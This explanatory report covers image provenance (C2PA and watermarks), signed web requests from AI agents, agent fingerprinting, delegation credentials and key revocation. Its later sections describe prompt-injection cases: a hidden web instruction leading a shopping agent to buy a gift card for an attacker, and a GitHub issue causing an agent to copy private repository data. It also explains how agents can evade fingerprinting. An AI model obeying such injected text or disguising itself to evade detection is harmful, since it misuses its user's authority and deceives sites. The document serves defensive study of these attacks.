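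They then submitted one AI-generated picture to C2PA's Verify site in three versions. The site found no credentials in the version without a manifest. It identified the version with the honest manifest as AI-generated, but displayed the one with the misleading manifest as human-edited and did not mention AI. The site warned only that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer.

Nemecek and colleagues proposed a joint check of the manifest and the watermark. It reports a contradiction when a valid manifest does not disclose AI but the watermark indicates it. To test whether the watermark would survive ordinary handling, they made three altered sets of the marked pictures before adding the misleading manifest. One set was compressed, another was cropped and resized, and the third was put through a simulated screenshot.

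| Watermark | Manifest | Result of the joint check | Pictures | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No evidence either way | 500 | All |
| Present | None | AI watermark only | 500 | All |
| Present | AI disclosed | Consistent | 500 | All |
| Present | AI not disclosed | Contradiction | 2,000 | All |

The last row contains the unaltered set and the three altered ones. The check counts a watermark as present if the detector reads at least 192 of the 256 bits (75%) correctly. An unmarked picture should match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, so the threshold is (192 − 128)/8 = 8 standard deviations above chance. If the bits are independent, fewer than one unmarked picture in a thousand trillion would reach it. The lowest-scoring marked picture, from the cropped set, still matched about 231 bits.

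The perfect score is unsurprising given such a wide margin. The rest of the procedure only reads fields from a manifest and applies a fixed rule, so the experiment mainly tested whether Pixel Seal survives mild processing. Nemecek and colleagues also knew which watermark to look for and which 256 bits it should contain. An ordinary verifier would need a detector for every generator that might have made the picture. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators.

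The test also left out signed photographs from real cameras, the photographs a newsroom would most want the check to accept. A false watermark reading, like those that Full Fact appeared to find with Google's detector, could make such a photograph look like a forgery. A forger could deliberately cause the same error by copying a generator's watermark onto a real photograph and exporting it from a certified editor whose signed record did not mention AI. The joint check would then report a contradiction.

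If a forger removes the watermark from an AI picture, the check fails completely because the misleading manifest is the only evidence left. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than a conflict between the manifest and the watermark.

The researchers used self-signed certificates, acting as their own certificate authority. The experiment therefore shows that the manifests were cryptographically valid, but not that a verifier using the C2PA trust list would accept them. The warning about the issuer was correct. Nemecek and colleagues expect the warning to disappear if someone opens a watermarked AI picture in a certified program such as Photoshop, edits it lightly and exports it, which is plausible but untested in their experiment. A certified editor should also record the parent picture, which would have no credentials of its own, and a careful verifier would notice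 that the history does not go back to a camera. In the experiment, by contrast, a script wrote the manifest and could name any program in it.

Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to check for existing watermarks before signing. This would prevent some false records, but the programs would need access to other companies' detectors.

### What the standard's defenders answer

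C2PA's defenders can reply that a manifest is a set of statements by an identified signer, and that C2PA never promised to check whether they are true. This is a good answer to the Integrity Clash, where the signature correctly identified the signer's key but the signer left out a fact. It also answers the case of a photograph of a screen well, since the camera did record light from the screen.

The reply does not cover the other failures. C2PA promises that a verifier can detect changes to the signed record, and Golaszewski and colleagues argue that accepting a revoked certificate defeats this promise, because someone with a compromised key can sign a new record. The replaced time-stamps and the altered location affect when and where a picture appears to have been taken, which users expect the record to protect. C2PA can answer that it never claimed to protect excluded bytes, but the checking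 tool did not warn users that those bytes were unprotected.

C2PA itself has also made a broader claim, stating in its FAQs that "faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards". Horshack had already disproved this with a memory card and a lens cap. C2PA's security guidance is more accurate and lists stolen keys and misuse of a signing program among the threats. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. That advice is sound where the record is the only evidence, but an editor who knows the photographer and has the original file can still use the record as one check among several.

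The identified signer is also usually software or a device. Since version 2.0, the core standard has not attributed content to people or organisations. C2PA gives privacy as the reason, which matters, for example, to a photographer working under a hostile government. But if someone exports a misleading picture from an editing program, the signature identifies only the program. Some groups are developing extensions that let people and organisations add their names.

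## Signatures on an agent's web requests

A website has to decide within moments whether to answer a request, and most requests now come from programs. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, attributed 57.4% of requests for web content on June 3, 2026 to automated systems, according to PPC Land (2026). A site owner may want to admit a search engine, charge a company that collects training data and turn away a password thief. To do this, the owner needs to know whose program is making each request.

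### Names and addresses

Every web request can carry a User-Agent line that names the visiting program. The visitor writes this line, so a forger can put anything there. For example, GreyNoise recorded 263,849 sessions in less than four weeks under the name Google-Extended, which no Google crawler uses. Google-Extended is a word that publishers put in robots.txt (the file that tells crawlers a site's rules) to keep their pages out of Google's AI training.

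Many sites don't check the name an agent gives. DataDome, which sells bot detection, visited 698,214 websites under a false AI assistant name, and PPC Land reports that 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged the visits.

Genuine AI traffic can also arrive without an AI name. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each visiting program different invented facts, such as a different home town for the same person. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the facts in each answer to identify which visitor had fetched the page. Many of the chatbots used the names of ordinary browsers, and some rotated through several.

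A better check compares the visitor's internet address with a list that the operator publishes, but the comparison must be exact. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) examined ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT about them. All the genuine requests and nearly all the false ones came from one network in Microsoft's cloud, where anyone can rent a server. OpenAI's list included 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.239, and more than 14,000 false requests came from 40.84.221.0. A site that compared only the network, or only the first three numbers of the address, would have accepted them.

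A site's copy of the list also has to be current. In August 2026 Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in one unannounced update. PPC Land calculates that a site using the old copy was missing two thirds of the addresses, so it could have turned away the real crawler.

Estimates of how often web requests falsely use the name of an AI crawler or agent vary widely. HUMAN Security studied two weeks of its customers' traffic in July 2025 and judged 5.7% of requests under 16 AI crawler names to be false. For ChatGPT-User the figure was 16.5%, or about two million requests a day. DataDome found 7.9 million false ChatGPT-User requests in February 2026, but the highest rate it found for any AI agent was nearly 2.4%, for PerplexityBot. The companies have different customers, and both sell protection against the problem they measure.

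*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found possible impersonation of 18 bots in one institution's website logs. If more than 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, its method classed requests from other networks as probably false. This method would have missed nearly all the false ChatGPT-User requests that HUMAN Security found, because they came from the same network as the genuine ones.

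### The fields of a signed request

Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google propose in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) that automated visitors sign their web requests. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, applies an existing standard for signing web messages. The responsible working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted the draft in September 2026, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for posting terms that crawlers must accept. The draft may still change.

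Here is a request from an invented agent to an invented travel site, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /flights?to=OSL HTTP/1.1
Host: travel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790000300;
    keyid="kX3f...9Qe";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNF...YCg==:
```

The Signature-Input line describes what the agent signed.

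- The brackets hold the covered components, the parts of the request that the signature protects. "@authority" is the site's name, travel.example. A signer must cover either this or "@target-uri", the full address of the page.
- "signature-agent" is the web address where the signer publishes its keys. The signer must cover it too, so that nobody can replace it with another address.
- "created" and "expires" count seconds since the start of 1970. This signature dates from 14:13:20 UTC on September 21, 2026 and lasts five minutes. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours.
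- "keyid" is a SHA-256 hash of the public key, which tells the verifier which key to use.
- "tag" is always "web-bot-auth", which marks the signature's purpose.

A request can carry several signatures, so the three lines share the label sig1 to show that they belong together. To sign, the agent writes out each covered component with its value, adds the contents of the Signature-Input line, and applies its private key to the resulting text.

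The signer publishes its public keys in a key directory, a small file on its site at the fixed path /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. Each entry contains a public key and its hash, and can include the dates between which the key is valid. The verifier, which may be the website receiving the request or a company that filters its traffic, follows these steps.

1. It checks that the tag is right, that the signature covers the Signature-Agent address, and that the signature has not expired.
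2. It looks in its stored keys for one with this keyid from https://agent.example. If it has none, it fetches the directory over a secure connection and looks there.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received.
4. It checks the signature against that text with the public key.
5. It records the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and applies the site's own rules.

"Unverified" includes cases where the verifier could not reach the directory. Meunier and Major advise against treating these requests as forgeries, because the directory may be offline.

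Fetching the directory is itself risky because the visitor chooses the address. A malicious visitor could give the address of a machine inside the website's private network, or of a server that sends an enormous file. Under the draft, verifiers should therefore refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each download.

### What a valid signature establishes

A successful check shows that someone holding a key published at https://agent.example signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. For example, a password thief can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

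A site can still recognise a visitor it has dealt with before. It can count the requests signed under an address, and give that address special access or block it, wherever on the internet the requests come from. A blocked operator can move to a new address. The draft does not try to prevent this because it is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

The draft lets a signer point to a key file at any path, not only in the fixed directory, so verifiers also have to record the file's full address. A secure connection proves which host served the file, but not who put it there. If a host lets users upload files, a forger could publish a key there, and a verifier that logged only the host's name would attribute the forger's requests to the host's owner.

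The protocol does not cover permission to act for a user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that a server sees the agent but not the person behind it. Multiple signatures do not fill this gap. Suppose Alice's agent uses another company's browser, and both sign the request. The browser's signature can cover the agent's signature, which shows that the browser forwarded a request the agent had already signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

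### Reusing a signed request

The example signature covers the site's name but not the page or the action. Suppose travel.example saves its visitors' headers in a log, and a thief reads the log within five minutes. The thief can attach the three signature lines to a request to cancel a booking, and the check will succeed because the site's name and the key address are unchanged. This attack, called a replay, doesn't require the private key. With the longest recommended signature lifetime, the thief would have a day to carry it out.

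Encryption hides the headers from strangers on the network, but the site's staff, logging services and filtering companies may see them. A signer can limit the damage by making the signature cover more of the request.

| Components covered | What a thief can do with a copied signature until it expires |
|---|---|
| Site name | Send any kind of request to any path on the site, with any content |
| Site name and method | Send the same kind of request (such as GET, which reads a page) to any path |
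| Site name, method and path | Send the same kind of request to that path, with different search terms or content |
| Method and full address | Change only the content sent with the request |
| Method, full address and body | Repeat the same request |

To cover a request's body with the signature, the agent hashes the content, sends the hash in a Content-Digest field and includes that field among the covered components. The verifier must then hash the content it received and compare the result with the digest, because the signature protects only the digest.

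Repeating a request to read a page does little harm, but repeating an order for a plane ticket could be expensive. The signer can prevent this by including a nonce, a value that the site accepts only once. If the site runs on 50 servers, they need a shared record of used nonces, or a thief could replay the request once on each server. A site can also reject a request and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce the site chooses. The draft does not require either side to use nonces.

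It also doesn't require agents to cover the method, path or body. Covering them would mean making a new signature for almost every request, while a reused signature takes up less space because web connections compress repeated headers. Requiring a hash of the body would also force agents to hold the whole body before sending it. Meunier and Major still advise against reusing signatures to save space, because anyone who sees a reusable signature can use it like a password.

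A signature that covers only the site's name can therefore comply with the standard but give little protection. A site that grants signed visitors special access should check which components the signature covers as well as whether it is valid. The signature on the ChatGPT agent request that Willison recorded covered the path, so a copy of it would have failed on any other page.

### Checking the address and the key together

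A verifier stores keys to avoid fetching a directory for every request. If it files each key under its keyid alone, an attacker could impersonate OpenAI, even though no two keys have the same hash in practice.

1. The attacker publishes a key at https://attacker.example and sends the site an ordinary signed request. The verifier fetches the key and stores it under its keyid.
2. The attacker sends a second request that gives https://chatgpt.com as its Signature-Agent address, and signs it with the same key.
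3. The verifier finds the keyid among its stored keys, the signature passes, and the site records a visit from OpenAI.

The signature covers the false address, but this doesn't prevent the forgery, because the attacker wrote the address before signing. The verifier would never fetch OpenAI's directory, so OpenAI could not notice or stop the forgery, even by replacing its own keys.

The draft therefore requires verifiers to look up the address and the key as a pair. For the second request, the verifier would find no record of this key at https://chatgpt.com. If it then fetched OpenAI's directory, the key would not be there either, and the verifier could not attribute the request to OpenAI. The mathematics of the signature is the same in both cases, so this is an example of the third route of forgery, a flaw in the software.

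### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, and HUMAN Security says it checks the signatures against OpenAI's keys. Google has begun signing some requests under the address https://agent.bot.goog for Google-Agent, which visits pages when a user asks it to. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google does not sign every request and advises sites to keep relying on addresses and names for now.

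Akamai, which filters traffic for websites, fetches the signer's directory and checks the signature before a request reaches the customer's site, according to its *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*. The customer then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block verified visitors. Cloudflare, which also filters traffic, runs a demonstration server for the protocol. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries. That total can include bots that don't sign their requests, since bots can also identify themselves by name and address.

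As long as Google leaves some Google-Agent requests unsigned, a site cannot reject unsigned requests under that name without turning away genuine ones, so a forger can omit the signature. As with model files, signing stops impostors only when sites know to expect a signature and refuse requests without one.

Many agents don't sign their requests. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern among them. Some operators have reasons not to identify themselves. Signing is also hard for agents that run on customers' own computers, because every customer could get at a signing key stored there. The operator could sign remotely instead, but would then have to handle each request.

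### Recognising agents that do not sign

A site can try to recognise an unsigned agent by its technical traits and behaviour, a method called fingerprinting. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. They ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each and had 56 students do the same tasks.

The agents moved the mouse pointer straight to each button, while the students left a continuous trail. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly. Those that typed left a few milliseconds between keys, much less than the students. ChatGPT's agent pasted with the Windows shortcut Ctrl+V even when its browser reported a Mac.

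The researchers trained a classifier to assign each session to one of the seven agents or to a human. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of each group's sessions that it identifies. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence used | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a task absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser settings, such as screen size and fonts | 0.82 | Not tested |
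| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The right-hand column is the better guide to performance on real websites, because their pages will differ from the researchers' own. Even there, the classifier could choose only among the seven agents and humans, so it would mislabel an eighth agent. The perfect score also comes from only about 109 human sessions, and zero errors in 109 sessions is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a site with a million human visits a day would mistake almost 30,000 of them for agents.

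Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added evidence from the connection, such as the encryption options a program offers and the order in which it requests files. They distinguished six agents, humans and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy on their own test website. Claude's and Gemini's agents had almost identical network traits but differed in how they used the mouse and keyboard. There is less evidence early in a visit, and the F1 score after three requests was only a little above 0.60, so an agent that reads one page and leaves may escape recognition.

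Agents can change much of what these methods measure. Browser Use is open-source, so anyone can replace the fixed typing delays in its code with random, human-like ones. Claude's browser agent normally fills in fields directly but switched to typing when the researchers told it to. Skyvern already reports a false screen size and time zone.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues tested six agents between January and May 2026 for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) and found that settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. A false setting can contradict something else the site observes, as the Windows shortcut contradicted the reported Mac. They could distinguish all six agents from humans and from one another, although some of the agents got past every defence on the test sites, including puzzles meant to stop bots.

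Commercial defences may rely more on what agents disclose about themselves. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed every task. The exception was Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot and probably recognised because it identified itself.

Fingerprinting also gives weaker evidence of origin than a signature. It can show that a visitor is probably running Browser Use, but thousands of people run the same software, and their sessions may look alike. A forger can pass as one of them by installing it.

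## Proof of whom an agent acts for

An online shop that receives a correctly signed order from an agent knows whose key signed it. The shop also needs to know which customer the agent is buying for, and whether that customer allowed the purchase.

### Why an agent is hard to identify

An agent consists of a model, a system prompt and a list of tools, and anyone who has the files can make an exact copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nothing cryptographic distinguishes two copies of a model or two copies of an API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request, like a password). An operator can also replace the model or rewrite the system prompt without changing the agent's name.

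Many agents do not have a key of their own. According to Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat each agent as a separate identity. If ten agents share a key and one deletes a database, the log shows which key was used but not which agent used it. Individuals often give an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US standards agency, warns that a service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person.

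Anyone who steals such a secret can use it from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. The malware ran AI tools already installed on those computers to help it search.

### The delegation chain

A delegation credential is a signed statement that an agent may do certain things for a named person or organisation. It replaces the shared secret with two signatures, one from the user and one from the agent. The user signs

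D = (agent's public key, permitted acts, limit, expiry),

and the agent then signs each act together with the hash of D and a nonce from the verifier:

σ = Sign(agent's private key, (H(D), act, nonce)).

Suppose Alice asks her agent for a coffee grinder. On Monday she signs a credential that lets the agent's key make one purchase of up to $50 before Friday. On Wednesday the agent finds a grinder for $42 and sends the shop the credential and a signed order. The shop then

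1. checks Alice's signature on the credential, using a public key it already has for her, perhaps from her customer account;
2. checks that the credential has not expired and that Alice has not revoked it;
3. checks the agent's signature on the order with the public key in the credential;
4. checks that the nonce is the one it sent;
5. compares the order with the permitted acts and the limit.

| What reaches the shop | Check that fails | Outcome |
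|---|---|---|
| The $42 order on Wednesday | None | Accepted |
| A $58 order on Wednesday | Limit | Rejected |
| A $42 order on Friday | Expiry | Rejected |
| A $42 order signed with another agent's key | Agent's signature | Rejected |
| A credential with the limit changed to $500 | Alice's signature | Rejected |
| Wednesday's order, sent again by a thief | Nonce | Rejected |
| A $42 order from a copy of the agent that also has its private key | None | Accepted |

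The copy in the last row succeeds because the chain identifies a key but cannot show which copy of the agent used it. Five copies could also buy from five different shops. Each shop would see one valid purchase under $50, but Alice would have spent $210. To enforce the limit, someone who sees all the orders, such as her card issuer, has to keep a running total.

Alice's agent may pass the job to a specialised shopping agent by signing a second credential for that agent's key. The verifier then has to check that the second credential allows no more than the first. Limits and dates are easy to compare, but permitted acts are harder because a program cannot easily decide whether "order kitchen equipment" falls within "household shopping". Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that services had no shared vocabulary for this comparison, and that no widely deployed token format carried a verifiable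 chain of delegations.

### Who vouches for the agent

A company can use its own infrastructure to authenticate its internal agents. The most mature method is SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs (workloads). Software on each machine inspects any program that requests an identity, for example by checking the digest of its files, and then issues a short-lived certificate or token. This identifies the running container, but not the model inside it.

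To identify the user as well as the agent, companies combine workload identities with OAuth, the standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account with another service. In an on-behalf-of exchange, the agent shows the company's login server its own credential and the user's token. The server issues a new token that lists the user and the agent in separate fields. The payments company Block runs SPIFFE and OAuth together. However, an outside service may have no reason to trust the company's login server. Ordinary OAuth tokens also work for anyone who steals them. An extension called DPoP prevents the use of stolen tokens by requiring a fresh signature from the agent's key each time.

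In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an operator publishes an agent card, a file on its website that lists the agent's name, skills and login requirements, and may sign it. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but no third party checks its claims. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Trustwave security analysis in which a malicious agent could use its card to attract most of the available tasks without impersonating anyone.

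A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that an agent's controller creates from a public key, without asking a registrar. Verifiers look up the name, often on a blockchain, to find the current key. Xu and colleagues tested their system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, and fees stayed below one dollar. Low fees also let one person create thousands of identities, and a new identifier shows only that its holder has the key. Proving anything more requires a further credential, signed by an issuer the verifier trusts.

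*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) adds a time-limited delegation from a responsible human to such an identifier.

Payment mandates are the closest to Alice's credential, because the user vouches for the agent. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys), describes how they work in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). A checkout mandate records what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate records how much to pay and by what means. Both start "open", with only the user's conditions, and become "closed" once the basket and price are final. If Alice is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. Otherwise the agent closes them within her conditions. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, turns the approval into evidence that the shop, the card network and the bank can each check while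 seeing only the parts they need.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, focuses on protecting the agent's keys. A separate program keeps one key for each agent and service in the computer's security hardware, so the model never handles them. The user signs a mandate with a passkey, a private key that a phone or computer unlocks with a fingerprint or similar check. The mandate lists the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, an expiry, and the actions that need fresh approval.

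The Authenticator also numbers its signatures. If a thief copied the key after signature 17, the thief and the real agent would both produce a signature 18. The service would accept whichever came first, then revoke the key when the second arrived. This exposes a clone, but only after it has had at least one chance to act.

Malware on the same computer could not copy the key, but it could request a signature from the Authenticator. The Authenticator therefore signs only for programs it recognises as part of the agent it launched. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat this check, and that nobody has yet built the full system, so its performance is unknown.

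| Design | Who vouches | What the verifier learns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | The company running the agent | Which program is running | Neither the model nor the user's wishes |
| OAuth on-behalf-of token | The login server | Which agent acts for which user | Outsiders may not trust the server |
| Signed agent card | The operator | What the operator claims | Nobody checks the claims |
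| Decentralised identifier | Nobody, until an issuer adds a credential | The same key as before | One person can have thousands |
| Payment mandate | The user | What the user allowed the agent to buy | Misuse within the limits |
| Agent Authenticator | The user, plus the hardware maker | What the user allowed, and how well the key is protected | No working system yet |

### Standards in progress

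Standards bodies are mostly adapting existing methods. In July 2026, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) described how to apply workload identities and OAuth to agents without inventing a new protocol. The group that wrote it includes engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group has since adopted the draft and continues it under a new name, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page. As recently as April, the draft's section on security considerations held the placeholder "TODO Security".

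One FIDO Alliance group, led by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, studies how people can delegate actions to agents. A second, led by Mastercard and Visa, is writing payment specifications based on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the transfer of AP2, and the version released at the same time lets agents buy things while the user is absent. The NIST post describes the alliance's work on authenticators for agents as still in its early phases.

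NIST is still at the planning stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed a demonstration of existing identity standards on AI agents. It asked for comments by April 2, including on how to limit the damage when malicious text misleads an agent. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which announces a November 10 talk, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. By November NIST had published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI.) Companies therefore have general advice from NIST but no tested design to follow.

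### A simulation of eight organisations

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much such checks help. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents and its own certificate authority, and ran most of the attacks inside one organisation or between two. They tried 14 kinds of attack on agents built on five language models, normally with 75 trials of each. Five models then voted on whether each attack had been stopped.

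Nguyen and Husain's system checks a request in stages, covering the sender's key, the certificate, and the agent's model, tools and system prompt. While the agent works, the system also applies fixed rules to every attempt to read or write a database. For each attack, the table compares results just before and just after they added the check aimed at it.

| Attack | Stopped before | Stopped after |
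|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| An impersonator presents a certificate that no member authority signed | 56% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 16% | 71% |
| Text that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction (no check targets this) | 51% | 52% |

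The 100% for the outsider follows from the design, because the program refuses any request without a key before it reaches a model. The 20% is more informative because it shows how rarely the models refused on their own.

Nguyen and Husain call the second attack "stolen certificate", but the attacker in that test did not steal a working credential. A thief with an agent's private key and its genuine certificate would pass both checks. The system cannot detect such a theft, so the organisation has to notice it and revoke the certificate. Nguyen and Husain did not measure how long that takes.

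In the fifth attack, a rule outside the model often stopped an agent that had been misled. One organisation asked another to record that a student, Sam Rivera, had graduated. Without the checks, the second organisation's agent saved the change. With them, the agent still tried, but a rule against writing to another organisation's records blocked it. The rule stopped 71% of these attempts and missed the rest because it worked only when the agent used the expected database command.

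Hidden instructions were hardly affected. The average also conceals large differences, since one model resisted 93% of them and two resisted none.

Overall, the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. That average depends on the choice of attacks. Nguyen and Husain selected many of them because they target what the system checks, whereas a real forger would choose an attack that works. The checks added only about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with them (92%) as without (91%).

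The simulation ran as a single program, so no signature crossed a network and no organisation had to distribute revocations to the others. The models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and old by late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more or fewer attacks. Four of the five judges were also among the models tested. Some model calls failed in the runs with few or no checks, which may have affected the "before" figures.

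### Valid signatures from misled agents

Hidden instructions are the hardest case for delegation. Suppose Alice's agent, while comparing grinders, reads a page containing invisible instructions for shopping assistants to buy a $49 gift card and send the code to an attacker's address. If the agent obeys, it signs an order under $50, before Friday, with the right key, so every check succeeds. This is the second route of forgery, in which an honest signer signs something false or unwanted. The malicious text is a prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues use the older term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker leads into misusing its legitimate authority.

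A more detailed credential reduces what the attacker can gain. Alice could name the product and the shop, as AP2's checkout mandate allows, but she would then have to know more about the purchase before delegating it, which removes some of the reason for using an agent. She could also approve the final order on her phone. In Ganesan's design, the approval covers the hash of that one action, so nobody can reuse it for another.

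| What Alice signs | Approvals | What a hidden instruction can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $50 before Friday | 1 | Any purchase up to $50 |
| The same, plus the product and shop | 1, with more to fill in | A worse or overpriced grinder from that shop |
| $50 before Friday, then the final order | 2 | Whatever Alice overlooks in the order |
| Every request the agent signs | Dozens, perhaps | Whatever she overlooks when she is tired of approving |

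Busier agents need more of a person's time for approvals. If a coding agent makes 200 signed requests a day and a developer spends ten seconds approving each, the approvals take 33 minutes a day. Requiring approval only for five risky actions, such as publishing software, cuts this to under a minute, but an attacker can then try to do harm through the other 195 requests, which need no approval.

People also stop reading the prompts. The NIST post compares this with a known attack in which thieves flood a victim's phone with login requests until the victim taps "allow". It mentions "flight plans", which let the user approve a set of actions together, as one way to ask less often. Ganesan limits approvals to the actions listed in the mandate but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people review them carefully.

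Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which an attacker posted a malicious issue (a problem report) in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue then copied information from its user's private repositories into a public one. It could do this because a single token covered every repository the user could reach. A mandate for one named repository would have prevented the copying. But if the job had required access to both a public and a private repository, the agent could still have copied text from one to the other with valid signatures.

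Ganesan's design also takes the website's name from the live connection rather than from the model, so a misled agent that contacts an impostor shop cannot produce a signature that the real shop would accept. The design doesn't protect Alice if a misled agent buys gift cards from the real shop.

Signed records can help after a purchase. Verifiable Intent lets a bank see what Alice authorised, so the bank could tell that she hadn't authorised an order for $58. But the record for the gift card would show that the agent stayed within her limits. Alice would have no signed evidence that the purchase was a mistake unless the mandate also recorded that she wanted a grinder.

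### Proof of the agent's current state

A credential cannot show what an agent is running after the credential is issued. Nguyen and Husain address this in the software they released alongside the simulation. An organisation puts its agent's approved model, tools and system-prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Every request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. In the simulation, the replacement model did its job normally, so its answers did not reveal the change, and only the comparison detected it.

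AgentDID instead uses a challenge, in which the verifier asks the agent for fresh evidence of its condition, such as its context, workload and available abilities, before giving it a task. This could catch an agent that advertises a skill it no longer has.

The reliability of the evidence depends on who produces it. In Nguyen and Husain's system, the agent's own host reports the model and prompt, so a dishonest host can report the approved ones while running others. Hardware attestation would make false reports harder, but an operator who has extracted a chip's key could still forge one. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing the agent's behaviour with that of its declared model, which needs no special hardware. This test would probably share a problem with audits of hosted models, where honest changes of settings can look like a substituted model.

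Even an accurate report would not show that Alice's agent had been misled, because its model, tools and system prompt are the approved ones and the malicious text came from a web page. The report could include a hash of everything the agent has read, but the hash changes with each page, even for agents that haven't been misled. To judge the text, the shop would need to see it, along with any private messages Alice had shared with the agent.

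State evidence also cannot show which copy is Alice's, because exact copies have the same state. To identify hers, the verifier still relies on a key that the other copies do not have.

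## How fast verifiers are repaired

If a thief copies the key that Alice's agent signs with, shops will keep accepting the thief's orders until someone notices the theft, someone publishes a repair (in this case, a notice that the key is no longer good) and each shop takes it up. The exposure window is the time from the first possible forgery until verifiers stop accepting such forgeries. It is the sum of those delays:

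W = t(notice) + t(publish) + t(uptake).

If a forger gets r forgeries accepted per day, the total is roughly r × W. Suppose the thief places 30 false orders a day, Alice notices after 5 days, her notice goes out a day later, and the shops take 14 more days to act on it. The shops then accept about 600 false orders. Halving the time Alice takes to notice would prevent 75 of them, and halving the time the shops take to act would prevent 210.

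The formula treats all verifiers as if they were repaired on the same day, but some take much longer than others. If half of the unrepaired shops adopt the repair each week, the average delay is about 10 days. After ten weeks, though, about one shop in a thousand still accepts the stolen key, and a forger who finds that shop can use the key there. The rate r can also rise after a repair comes out, because other forgers can learn from the patch where the flaw was.

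### Expiry, rotation and revocation

Signers have three ways to retire a key.

| Method | When it takes effect | What the verifier needs | How long a stolen key can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | On a date set in advance | A correct clock | Until that date |
| Rotation | When the signer replaces the key on schedule | A current list of keys | Until the signer drops the old key and the verifier refreshes its list |
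| Revocation | After someone notices a problem | A way to look up revoked keys, and the habit of using it | Until someone notices and the verifier looks |

Expiry and rotation work even if nobody discovers the theft, so they limit exposure before it is noticed as well as during the other steps. Revocation can be much faster, but it only affects verifiers that check for it. This is why a certified checking tool still accepted one of the forged Nikon pictures in 2026, months after Nikon revoked the certificates.

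Browser makers have come to rely more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Someone who steals a certificate's key will then be able to use it for at most 47 days, even against a browser that never checks for revocations.

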